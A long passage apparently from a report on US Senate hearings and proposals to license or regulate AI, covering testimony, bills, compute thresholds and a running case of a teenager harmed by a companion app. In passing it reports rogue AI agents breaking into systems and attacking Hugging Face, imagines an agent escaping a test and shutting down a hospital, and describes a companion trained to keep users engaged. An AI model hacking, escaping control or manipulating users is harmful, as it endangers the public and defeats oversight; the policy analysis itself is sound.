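Marcus modelled his proposal on the FDA. Before releasing an AI product to 100 million people, a company would have to make a safety case, arguing from evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside scientists would review it. Companies could still do research and release products to a million or even ten million people. A "nimble monitoring agency" could recall products after release. Marcus thought the job needed a cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks and the technology moved so fast, though he said he was not an expert on agencies.

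Marcus had in mind Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. In February 2023 it had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Marcus would have temporarily withdrawn the product, but Microsoft did not. Under his plan, Microsoft would not have made that decision alone.

Montgomery argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, which means rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses and set the strictest rules for them. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with AI and would assess the impact of high-risk systems, including tests for bias. Existing regulators would enforce all this in their own fields. When Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so. But she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence, and when Cory Booker of New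 Jersey asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble new agency, she said "absolutely".

None of the three was thinking mainly of companion apps, and their plans would have treated the start-up in Dana's case differently. Altman's agency would not have covered it unless the persuasion test applied, because it used a modest model that someone else had built. It also had far fewer users than Marcus's threshold of 100 million. Montgomery's rules could have covered it from its first day if Congress had listed companionship for minors as a high-risk use, but of the existing regulators she relied on, only the FTC could have enforced them.

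Hirono raised another difficulty with regulating uses. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, and its developer doesn't know in advance which one a user will ask for.

### Which senators wanted one, and what worried the rest

Graham, Booker and Peter Welch of Vermont spoke most clearly in favour of an agency. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant, and thought the threat of losing a licence would make companies careful. Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars. Welch, who had sponsored the House version of Bennet's platform commission bill the year before, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology by itself.

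Dick Durbin hoped Congress would create "a great US agency" but wondered what the agency could do about AI from abroad. Altman replied that American power over the chip supply chain could help the United States set standards that other countries would have to follow.

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, was more doubtful. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as his state's attorney general. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". He said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and he counted the FDA among the failures.

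Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, expected the industry to capture any agency, because he thought that had been the pattern for a hundred years. He proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade. Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought the courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. On social media, the courts have been faster, as Hawley suggested. The big wave of lawsuits produced a verdict against Meta and YouTube in about four years, and Congress still hasn't passed a law on ranking.

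Marcus shared the worry about capture. He warned of rules so expensive that only big companies could follow them, while nothing else changed. Altman's answer was to put the heaviest duties on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and lighter ones on start-ups and open-source developers. That would protect competition, but it would also have spared Dana's start-up the heaviest duties.

John Kennedy of Louisiana suggested that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush to regulate it anyway. He asked each witness for two or three specific rules, and said he wasn't sure he agreed with Marcus's FDA-style review. Hirono couldn't yet see how licensing would work for something so varied. She noted that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing anyone.

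### July 2023: tests, licences and recalls

By the next hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal had decided that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. He wanted it to write rules and also fund research into defences against dangerous AI. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal; and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *TASRA*.

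Amodei wanted every powerful new model to pass safety tests before release, some run by outside groups and government security experts. He mainly feared that AI would soon help people make biological weapons. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that he had no preference between a new agency and new powers for an existing one. He cared more about speed and named 2025 and 2026 as the target. Both years have almost passed without a federal law requiring such tests. Amodei also warned that nobody yet knew how to detect everything a model could do, and that without better measurement any regulator's approval would be a "rubber stamp".

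Bengio wanted licences for the people and organisations that build powerful AI. Licence holders would have to assess and reduce potential harm and allow independent audits, and governments would restrict systems with unacceptable risks. He calculated that the right regulation and liability rules might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. He didn't show the senators how he reached that figure, so it is best read as a measure of his confidence. He wanted non-profit laboratories in several allied countries to work on defences against the remaining risk.

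Russell said there was "no doubt" that the United States would need an agency, because AI might one day produce most of the country's economic output. But he didn't expect the agency to match the industry's resources. He said investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups working on artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people in every important ability), about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget.

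His solution was to give companies good reason to pay for the expensive work of understanding their models. The law would list things an AI system must never do, such as break into other computers, copy itself or help terrorists build biological weapons. If a system did one of them, the company would have to take it off the market until it could show that the system would never do it again.

This approach is the best answer anyone gave to Blumenthal's worry about resources, because the agency would only have to establish that a system had broken a rule, which is much easier than predicting whether it will. It works less well for social media feeds. Russell told the senators that algorithms trained to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate their users. That kind of harm builds up over months, and an official could not point to a single forbidden act.

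An agency would need data from platforms, and Russell had found such data hard to get. His team spent three years negotiating a research agreement with a large platform, but the platform then backed out. An official at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told him that about nine other people had reported the same experience.

The three witnesses also agreed that AI companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. Such a rule could have alerted an agency to Dana's start-up months earlier, if it had covered small companies too.

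### September 2023: Microsoft, Nvidia and "half measures"

Blumenthal and Hawley opened the September 12 hearing with their own framework, which included licences and an independent oversight body. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported both. He compared a licence for the most advanced models and riskiest uses to a driving licence, which people need before they drive. But he thought giving everything to one agency would be a mistake. The FDA, for example, should go on approving drugs, and would therefore have to learn to assess AI. Smith's plan combined the new agency Altman had proposed with the existing regulators Montgomery wanted to rely on.

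William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, took a position closer to Montgomery's. He said existing laws already covered many uses of AI, and that high-risk sectors could have stricter licensing where necessary. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence science fiction. He also told the senators that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development, which contradicted what Altman had told Durbin about chips. Nvidia, which sells chips worldwide, had an obvious interest in that view.

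Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made the most searching criticism. In the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures". He argued that companies turn them into box-checking and that these measures don't address companies' business model. He wanted Congress to impose duties of loyalty and care, treat harmful design as a product defect, and ban some systems outright, including software that claims to recognise emotions.

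Hartzog said little about who should enforce these rules, but his argument applies to any agency that might. A licensing office that only checked whether a company had done its tests could approve an AI companion trained to keep lonely teenagers talking. The office would need a law setting out what companies owe their users. The Warren–Graham bill, introduced that July, was an attempt to define those duties.

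Hawley then asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing's chatbot, which both men believed was 13. Smith, who was under oath, wouldn't commit to a higher limit, though he agreed that the law should constrain his company. He said a chatbot could help an eighth grader learn algebra, and that Microsoft had fixed the Sydney problem within a day. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith replied that he wasn't asking for trust, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

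Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Kennedy said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and predicted it would take small steps.

### The closed forums and the 2024 roadmap

The next day, Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). He had held nine by December. Altman, Smith, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk attended the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates, but the public and the press could not watch. Hawley had pointedly thanked Smith for answering questions in public. Blumenthal called the forums complementary to his own hearings.

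The forums left no public transcript, so nobody outside the room can check how much support Schumer found there for an agency, or what kind of agency people meant. The case for closed meetings is that senators can ask basic questions without embarrassment and executives may be franker.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published their roadmap for AI policy. They did not propose an agency. Their most prominent recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On regulation, the four senators held that existing laws apply to AI and asked committees to look for gaps. Their closest step to licensing was to ask committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. They were also concerned about social media's effect on mental health, but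 supported only further study and action by existing agencies.

A new regulator was probably left out because two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on every line, and it was among the most divisive ideas from the hearings. More research money was among the least divisive. President Biden had also somewhat reduced the pressure for a new agency in October 2023 with an executive order that assigned AI work to existing departments.

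In September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee also heard from former insiders at AI companies, whom Hendrix (2024) lists in *Transcript*. One of them, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, asked for transparency rules, outside audits, whistleblower protections and clearer liability, all of which Congress could provide without creating an agency.

### Altman and Smith in 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman and Smith testified again, this time at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. The committee's new chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed most AI regulation. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, also testified. All four witnesses urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw as a notable shift for some of them. Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune,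 2025). Now he told Cruz that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" and asked for a single, light federal framework.

Altman had given a similar reason in 2023. When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, he first mentioned slowing down American companies so much that China got ahead. But he also said that licensing was for systems more powerful than those of 2023. OpenAI's models were far more capable by 2025, so his argument for a licence should have become stronger.

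Politics explains the change better. In 2023 the president and the Senate majority were open to regulation, and a company that asked for it earned goodwill. In 2025 neither was open to it, and asking for licensing would have annoyed them. Some critics think Altman wanted licensing only to keep out competitors. He did ask for start-ups and open-source developers to be exempt, which is evidence against that view, though a company risks little by asking for a law that may never pass.

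Other parts of his 2023 testimony also soon went out of date. He told Ossoff and Hawley that OpenAI did not try to maximise engagement, and was so short of chips that it would prefer people to use its products less. By October 2025, OpenAI staff had a target for more daily users. He told Booker that he "wouldn't say never" to advertising, and in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. This does not show that he misled the senators, but it does show why a company's description of its incentives is a poor substitute for a rule, since those incentives can change once the company has more chips.

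### Parents testify about chatbots

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime held a hearing on harm from chatbots on September 16, 2025, five days after the FTC sent its orders about AI companions. Hawley now chaired the subcommittee because Republicans had won the Senate. The witnesses included Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who had sued Character Technologies, and Adam Raine's father, Matthew, who was suing OpenAI.

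A Texas mother testified anonymously about her son, who had harmed himself after using Character.AI. She told the senators that when she sued, the company tried to move the case into private arbitration. It argued that her son had accepted its terms at 15 and that those terms capped its liability at $100.

Her account explains much of why liability appealed to Hawley and the parents. The parents were already in court, and they wanted Congress to make sure their lawsuits could continue. They also asked for protections that a lawsuit can't provide in time, such as safety testing before release and age checks. These are jobs for a regulator, but the debate had moved away from creating one.

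Later that month, Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective design. In October, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The GUARD Act might have kept Dana off the app, and her family could have sued under the AI LEAD Act after she was hurt.

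The companies acted faster than Congress. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced it was building a system to estimate users' ages. Character.AI announced new limits for minors the day after the senators introduced the GUARD Act. The hearing probably contributed to these decisions, but the FTC, state attorneys general and the parents' lawyers were also pressing the companies at the time.

### Rogue agents and product liability

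Hawley took up liability again on September 30, 2026, at a hearing of a Homeland Security subcommittee that he also chaired. The hearing came one day after the White House accord. AI agents had been breaking into outside computer systems, and about 1,000 of them had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman declined an invitation to testify. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

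Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a bill Hawley was planning, which he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called the AI Agent Accountability Act. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and the criminal penalties for hacking would apply to a company or user who deployed an agent to commit crimes. "At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said of AI agents, and a company that makes a product recklessly should pay for the damage.

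Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law could do some of this, through the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and through state injury law. He said hacking laws fit less well because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard lawmakers wrote for human hackers. As LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also wanted victims to be able to sue under the federal hacking law. For deaths and serious injuries, he proposed strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful.

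Recklessness and strict liability differ greatly in practice. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, shuts down a hospital's emergency room, and a patient dies. Under a recklessness standard, the family would have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which would probably take years of argument over internal documents. Under Ohm's proposal, they would only have to show that the agent caused the death. Strict liability therefore gives a company more reason to prevent accidents, but less credit for precautions that fail.

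Other witnesses wanted outside scrutiny of the companies before anything went wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees while a model is in development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to keeping AI under control. Both ideas would give plaintiffs better evidence. They would also need an official to decide which researchers qualify, read the logs and act when a company refuses, which is much of the work an agency would do.

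The senators did not agree on a remedy. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, stressed competition with China. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments. Blumenthal promoted a bill he had written with Hawley that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Hawley wanted new rules but objected to letting the companies write them, and to the antitrust exemption some had asked for.

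His position had changed little since 2023, when he first asked why people couldn't just sue. But control of the committees had changed, and it will change again in January 2027, when Democrats take over.

### The bills that followed

Most of the main proposals from the hearings have a matching bill or draft.

| Proposal | Raised by | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A commission for platforms and AI | Welch, May 2023 | Bennet and Welch reintroduced their bill two days later |
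| A licence that officials can revoke | Altman and Graham, May 2023 | The Warren–Graham bill in July, for dominant platforms; the Blumenthal–Hawley framework in September, for AI |
| Rules for high-risk uses, enforced by existing bodies | Montgomery, May 2023 | A bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar in November 2023, giving the job to the Commerce Department |
| A right to sue | Hawley, May 2023 | A bill in June 2023 to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230; the AI LEAD Act in 2025; the planned AI Agent Accountability Act in 2026 |
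| Government testing of models | Amodei, July 2023 | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on the Energy Department, 2025 |
| Protection of minors from chatbots | Parents, September 2025 | The GUARD Act, October 2025 |

The order of events makes the hearings look slightly more influential than they were. Bennet had already proposed his commission in 2022, and Graham said that same year that he was working with Warren on a regulator. The May hearing had more influence on the Section 230 bill, because Altman told Graham there that he didn't think that law was the right framework for AI. Even so, when Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote in December 2023, Cruz objected and it did not pass.

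Montgomery's position is the closest to what the government later adopted. Like her, the White House told Congress to leave AI to existing regulators, in March 2026. But she had also asked for a list of high-risk uses, compulsory impact assessments and a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Congress has left AI to the existing regulators and has not enacted her other proposals.

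## Proposals for an agency that approves or licenses AI

Scholars had designed ways to approve algorithms years before Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to require licences for powerful AI. Matthew Scherer and Andrew Tutt, both lawyers, and Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, published three of the best-known designs in 2016 and 2017. The designs differed mainly in when officials should step in. The senators who later proposed licensing aimed it at the largest models, so most of their proposals would not cover feeds or companion apps.

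### Tutt's FDA for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt argues that courts will struggle with software that learns. The harm can be hard to measure or to trace to the software. Even when it is traced, it may be unclear whom to blame, because no programmer wrote the behaviour that caused it. Tutt therefore proposes an agency that could act before anyone is hurt. It would classify algorithms by their design, their complexity and the harm they could do, including through misuse. It could set standards, require disclosures and restrict how people use an algorithm. Only the most dangerous algorithms would need approval before sale, based on trials showing that they are safe and work as promised.

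Tutt sketched a scale to show how an agency might sort algorithms by complexity. A Type 0 algorithm follows fixed instructions. Type 1 is somewhat unpredictable, but in ways an expert can easily explain. Type 2 is a black box that nobody can readily predict or explain. Type 3 can pass a Turing test, in which people talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Type 4 can repeatedly improve itself.

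Tutt's scale is out of date. Almost every large feed is type 2, so that class is too broad to be useful. In a 2025 Turing test run by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a persona. On that evidence, Dana's companion might well count as type 3, which Tutt labelled "sentient". Sorting by potential harm works better, because an agency could put every companion app for teenagers in a high-risk class regardless of how the software works.

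Tutt's agency could have kept Dana's app off the market. The start-up would have had to give the app to some teenagers, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups felt and how often they saw their friends. A trial like that can reveal harm that no user would notice. But approval would cover only the version tested, and the app kept learning from its users. The agency would therefore have to approve the goal of the training as well. Before any trial began, it could then have refused a companion trained on session length.

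### Scherer's certificates

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer doubted that any agency could keep unsafe AI off the market, because developers need no large factory, may work in different countries, and may combine parts whose makers never spoke to each other. The agency Scherer proposed would certify systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones.

Certification would instead determine which liability rule applies when a system injures someone. If the system is certified, the victim would have to prove that a company was negligent. If it is not, the companies behind it would be strictly liable. They would also be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole award from any one of them.

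Suppose a companion app causes ten serious injuries a year, and a court would award $5 million for each. The company owes $50 million a year without a certificate. If it has one, it owes damages only when victims can prove carelessness. If they can in three cases, it owes $15 million. The certificate is then worth up to $35 million a year to the company, even though the agency forbids nothing. But a start-up with only $2 million can't lose more than that either way, so it has little reason to apply for a certificate. Compulsory insurance would restore much of the incentive, because an insurer would charge far more to cover an uncertified app.

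Scherer's scheme would cover companies the agency had never heard of. Dana's start-up could have launched quietly and still been strictly liable from its first day. Her family wouldn't need internal documents showing what the company knew, though they would still have to prove that the app caused her injuries. The scheme is much weaker against a feed that makes millions of people slightly worse off, because strict liability helps only those who sue, and few users would have an injury large enough to sue over.

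### Shneiderman's safety board

Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. Its most distinctive function would be investigating failures, as the National Transportation Safety Board does with plane crashes. Shneiderman also wanted independent reviewers to examine plans for important systems in advance, as zoning boards do with buildings, and inspectors to monitor systems in use, as they do in meat plants.

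The transportation board can demand records and wreckage, but it can't fine an airline or write a rule. Federal law also keeps its reports out of damages suits. A similar protection for an algorithms board would ease the problem Meta's researchers faced, since a company would have less to fear from an honest account of what went wrong. However, plaintiffs would lose some useful evidence.

A board like this would be best at investigating failures that look like coincidences. In Critch and Russell's story of the stress chatbot that led circles of friends to quit their jobs, nobody would sue, because each decision seemed reasonable on its own. An investigator with the conversation logs of everyone in a circle could find the common cause. Companies would have to keep those logs, as airliners carry flight recorders.

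It also requires someone to notice a failure, and a feed that gradually fills with dieting posts is harder to notice than a plane crash. The board would probably have investigated Dana's companion only after she reached hospital. Its report might then have protected users of every other companion app, which neither a damages award nor an FTC order against one start-up would do.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

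Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley brought a one-page framework for a law to their September 2023 hearing. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage risks, control its training data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

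These conditions concern a company's procedures more than any particular model, and the licence doesn't require an inspector to test each model. A company could meet every condition and still release a model that Tutt's agency would have refused, which is close to what Woodrow Hartzog meant by "half measures".

In addition to the licence, the framework would have let victims and state attorneys general sue AI companies, and Section 230 would not have protected the companies. It also called for strict limits on generative AI for children and a public database of incidents. These provisions would have done more for Dana than the licence, because her start-up used someone else's model and might not have counted as a developer. Congress would have had to list companionship for minors as a high-risk use to be sure the licence requirement covered the start-up.

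The two senators never turned the whole outline into a bill. Their 2025 bill on testing by the Energy Department covers much less.

### Romney's proposals

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, released a narrower plan in April 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. It addressed only extreme dangers, namely AI that helps someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. The plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) that were either general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field such as bioengineering.

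The government would get involved at three points. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of advanced computing power would vet their customers. Developers would notify officials of large training runs and guard the models against theft. They would also need a licence before releasing a model. The early notice is an advantage over a plan that starts at release, because a thief can steal a dangerous model before then.

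The four senators at first left open who would do all this, listing a coordinating body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as options. In December 2024, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, they introduced a bill to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, where it died about two weeks later when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

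A plan this narrow is easier for both parties to accept because almost everyone opposes AI that helps build nerve gas, and because the plan leaves out everything people usually complain about in feeds and chatbots.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on September 3, 2026, and introduced on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

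The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of outside experts. It would immediately pause work on advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill defines advanced AI as AI trained using at least 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI.

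Stan adds that, after the pause, companies could build or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also submit a plan for each system before developing it and need final approval before releasing it to the public. The proposal combines the company licence in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework with the product approval that Tutt wanted.

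The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. The president can already fire a cabinet secretary at will, so *Slaughter* does not affect the design. But a president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts in the department empty, and a Congress that wanted the same could withhold the department's funding. Even with willing officials, a pause that began in early 2027 would last until 2031 if the department took four years to issue its rules, the average that auditors found for federal rules. The sponsors could shorten the pause by letting the department issue temporary rules.

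Superintelligence itself would remain banned permanently. Stan reports that the text defines it in two ways, either of which is enough:

- a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
- a system that could devise and carry through a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, used a broader definition. It included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they published it, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If so, the summary's definition came close to banning a product already on sale. The bill's wording is narrower, but it is still unclear whether "human" performance means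 that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. The choice could decide whether a model is legal, because an average adult can't prove theorems or translate Hungarian.

The other half of the definition avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because no safe test can show that a system is able to destroy humanity. To get around this, the bill uses "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar presented these as grounds for a ban, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials. The difference matters for deception, because almost any chatbot will tell a convincing lie if a user asks for one in a story. A literal ban would therefore cover Dana's companion and nearly every other chatbot in the country.

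The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution by law. Courts refuse to enforce criminal laws too vague for people to follow. A prosecutor could quite easily enforce the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but would have a much harder time with the phrase "most domains or tasks".

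Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues believe, but they come from people who have seen the technology from the inside and could hurt their careers by speaking out.

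Even some allies had reservations, including the safety campaigner Brendan Steinhauser, who praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Others, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. But the pause would start before any such agreement existed, whereas Reagan kept his missiles until the treaty was signed. The comparison therefore supports a negotiated pause better than the one in the bill.

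Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless the sponsors introduce it again. An earlier House bill, from June, would create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence, but it has even less support. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, sponsored it (wtfvote.us, *To establish the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the American Institute of Physics lists no co-sponsors (*Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

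### Computing power as the threshold

Every licensing law has to determine who needs a licence, and for AI that is the hardest technical step. Romney, Sanders and their colleagues all relied on the computing power used in training. Engineers can estimate it for a language model before training begins:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a new frontier model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (the fragments of words in the training text) takes about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. This exceeds both Romney's threshold and the Sanders–Casar threshold.

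Dana's start-up could have built its companion on another company's free model. A model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the smallest Llama 3 model that Meta released in 2024, takes about 7 × 10²³ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, a fourteenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. The extra training that taught the companion to keep Dana talking could have used a billion tokens of the start-up's own users' conversations. That would add about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/200,000 of the threshold.

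A large feed also falls below the Sanders–Casar threshold. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Zhai and colleagues at Meta, describes a recommendation model that ranked posts on a platform with billions of users. Its quality kept improving with more computing power, up to roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3. That is about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. But the model had 1.5 trillion parameters, so Jason Matheny's suggested limit of 100 billion would have covered it. Recommendation models have so many parameters because they need vast tables of numbers to represent individual posts and users, though they use only a few entries at a time. A parameter limit would therefore cover feeds only by accident, and engineers could probably redesign the tables to avoid it.

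The threshold also becomes less useful for frontier models as methods improve. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall 64-fold over the four years that a federal rule typically takes. A model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ by the end, well under both thresholds. Lawmakers could let officials adjust the number, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on the Energy Department sets it at 10²⁶ and allows another definition only with congressional approval, according to Congress Docket.

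Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends training compute as a first filter for selecting models for closer examination. That seems right for weapons and hacking, where the most capable models usually cause the most concern and officials can calculate the number of operations before training starts. The filter doesn't help with products whose danger has little to do with model size.

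### Capability tests and intended use

A capability test measures what a system can do. Evaluators might give a model access to a computer with known weaknesses and see whether it breaks in, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. Frontier models are the obvious subjects for these tests. The feed would pass all of them because it can't even write a sentence. Dana's companion would also pass, unless the list of dangerous abilities included persuasion, as Altman once suggested to Ossoff.

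Testing models for persuasiveness would be worthwhile, since it depends surprisingly little on model size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent and mattered more than scale. After such training, a free model with 8 billion parameters was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. This is only indirect evidence about companions, because changing someone's view on a tax in one conversation is different from keeping a lonely teenager talking for seven months, but it shows why a threshold based on model size can miss companions.

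Rules based on intended use classify a product by what the company sells it for. They work well for software that reads X-rays or screens job applicants. But a general-purpose model has no particular use until a customer gives it one, and the maker of an AI companion can avoid a strict category by changing its advertising, as the start-up did when it marketed its product as a friend instead of a treatment. Lawmakers may also leave a use off the list. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to classify the recommendation systems of the largest social networks as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the final law left them out.

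A law could also count users. That catches the feed easily, but only after it has become popular, and it exempts small companies.

| Test | Large video feed | Dana's companion | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁵ operations | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Missed | Missed | Caught, narrowly |
| Ability to help with weapons or hacking | Missed | Missed | Caught if the tests bring it out |
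| Ability to persuade or manipulate | Probably missed, since it writes nothing | Could be caught | Probably caught |
| Intended use | Caught only if the law lists feeds | Caught only if the law lists companions | Hard to classify |
| More than 50 million monthly users | Caught | Missed | Caught only after it becomes popular |

No single row covers all three. A law that named personalised feeds and companion chatbots for minors, and separately set a computing threshold for frontier models, would cover them with much less argument over definitions. It would also make clear that regulating them takes different kinds of expertise, since knowing how to tell whether a model could attack a power grid gives someone no special insight into why a 13-year-old is still using a feed or chatbot at two in the morning.

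### Barriers to entry

Licences tend to favour companies that can afford them. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, and the trials are an additional cost. OpenAI could easily pay such a fee, but a start-up with little money could not.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing fit the harms they are meant to prevent, and whether anyone could make them work. They argue that many proposals don't fit the harms they target, and that some harms blamed on AI might respond better to ordinary reforms that don't mention AI. They also argue that regulators cannot satisfy every goal at once. For example, a strict licence may make AI safer but also leave it in the hands of three or four companies.

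Supporters reply that a licence would add little to the existing barrier for frontier models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train. The FDA also waives its fee for a small company's first application, and an AI agency could do the same. These answers are good for frontier models but less convincing for companion apps, which a few engineers can build in a month. Exempting small companies would again let Dana's start-up through. Standard tests that start-ups could afford would be a better compromise, although someone would have to develop them first.

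The mismatch that Guha and colleagues describe is the stronger half of their critique. Frontier licensing is a poor remedy for the problems with feeds, even if officials administer it well, and the Sanders–Casar pause wouldn't change what children now see on video apps.

### Systems that are hard to test

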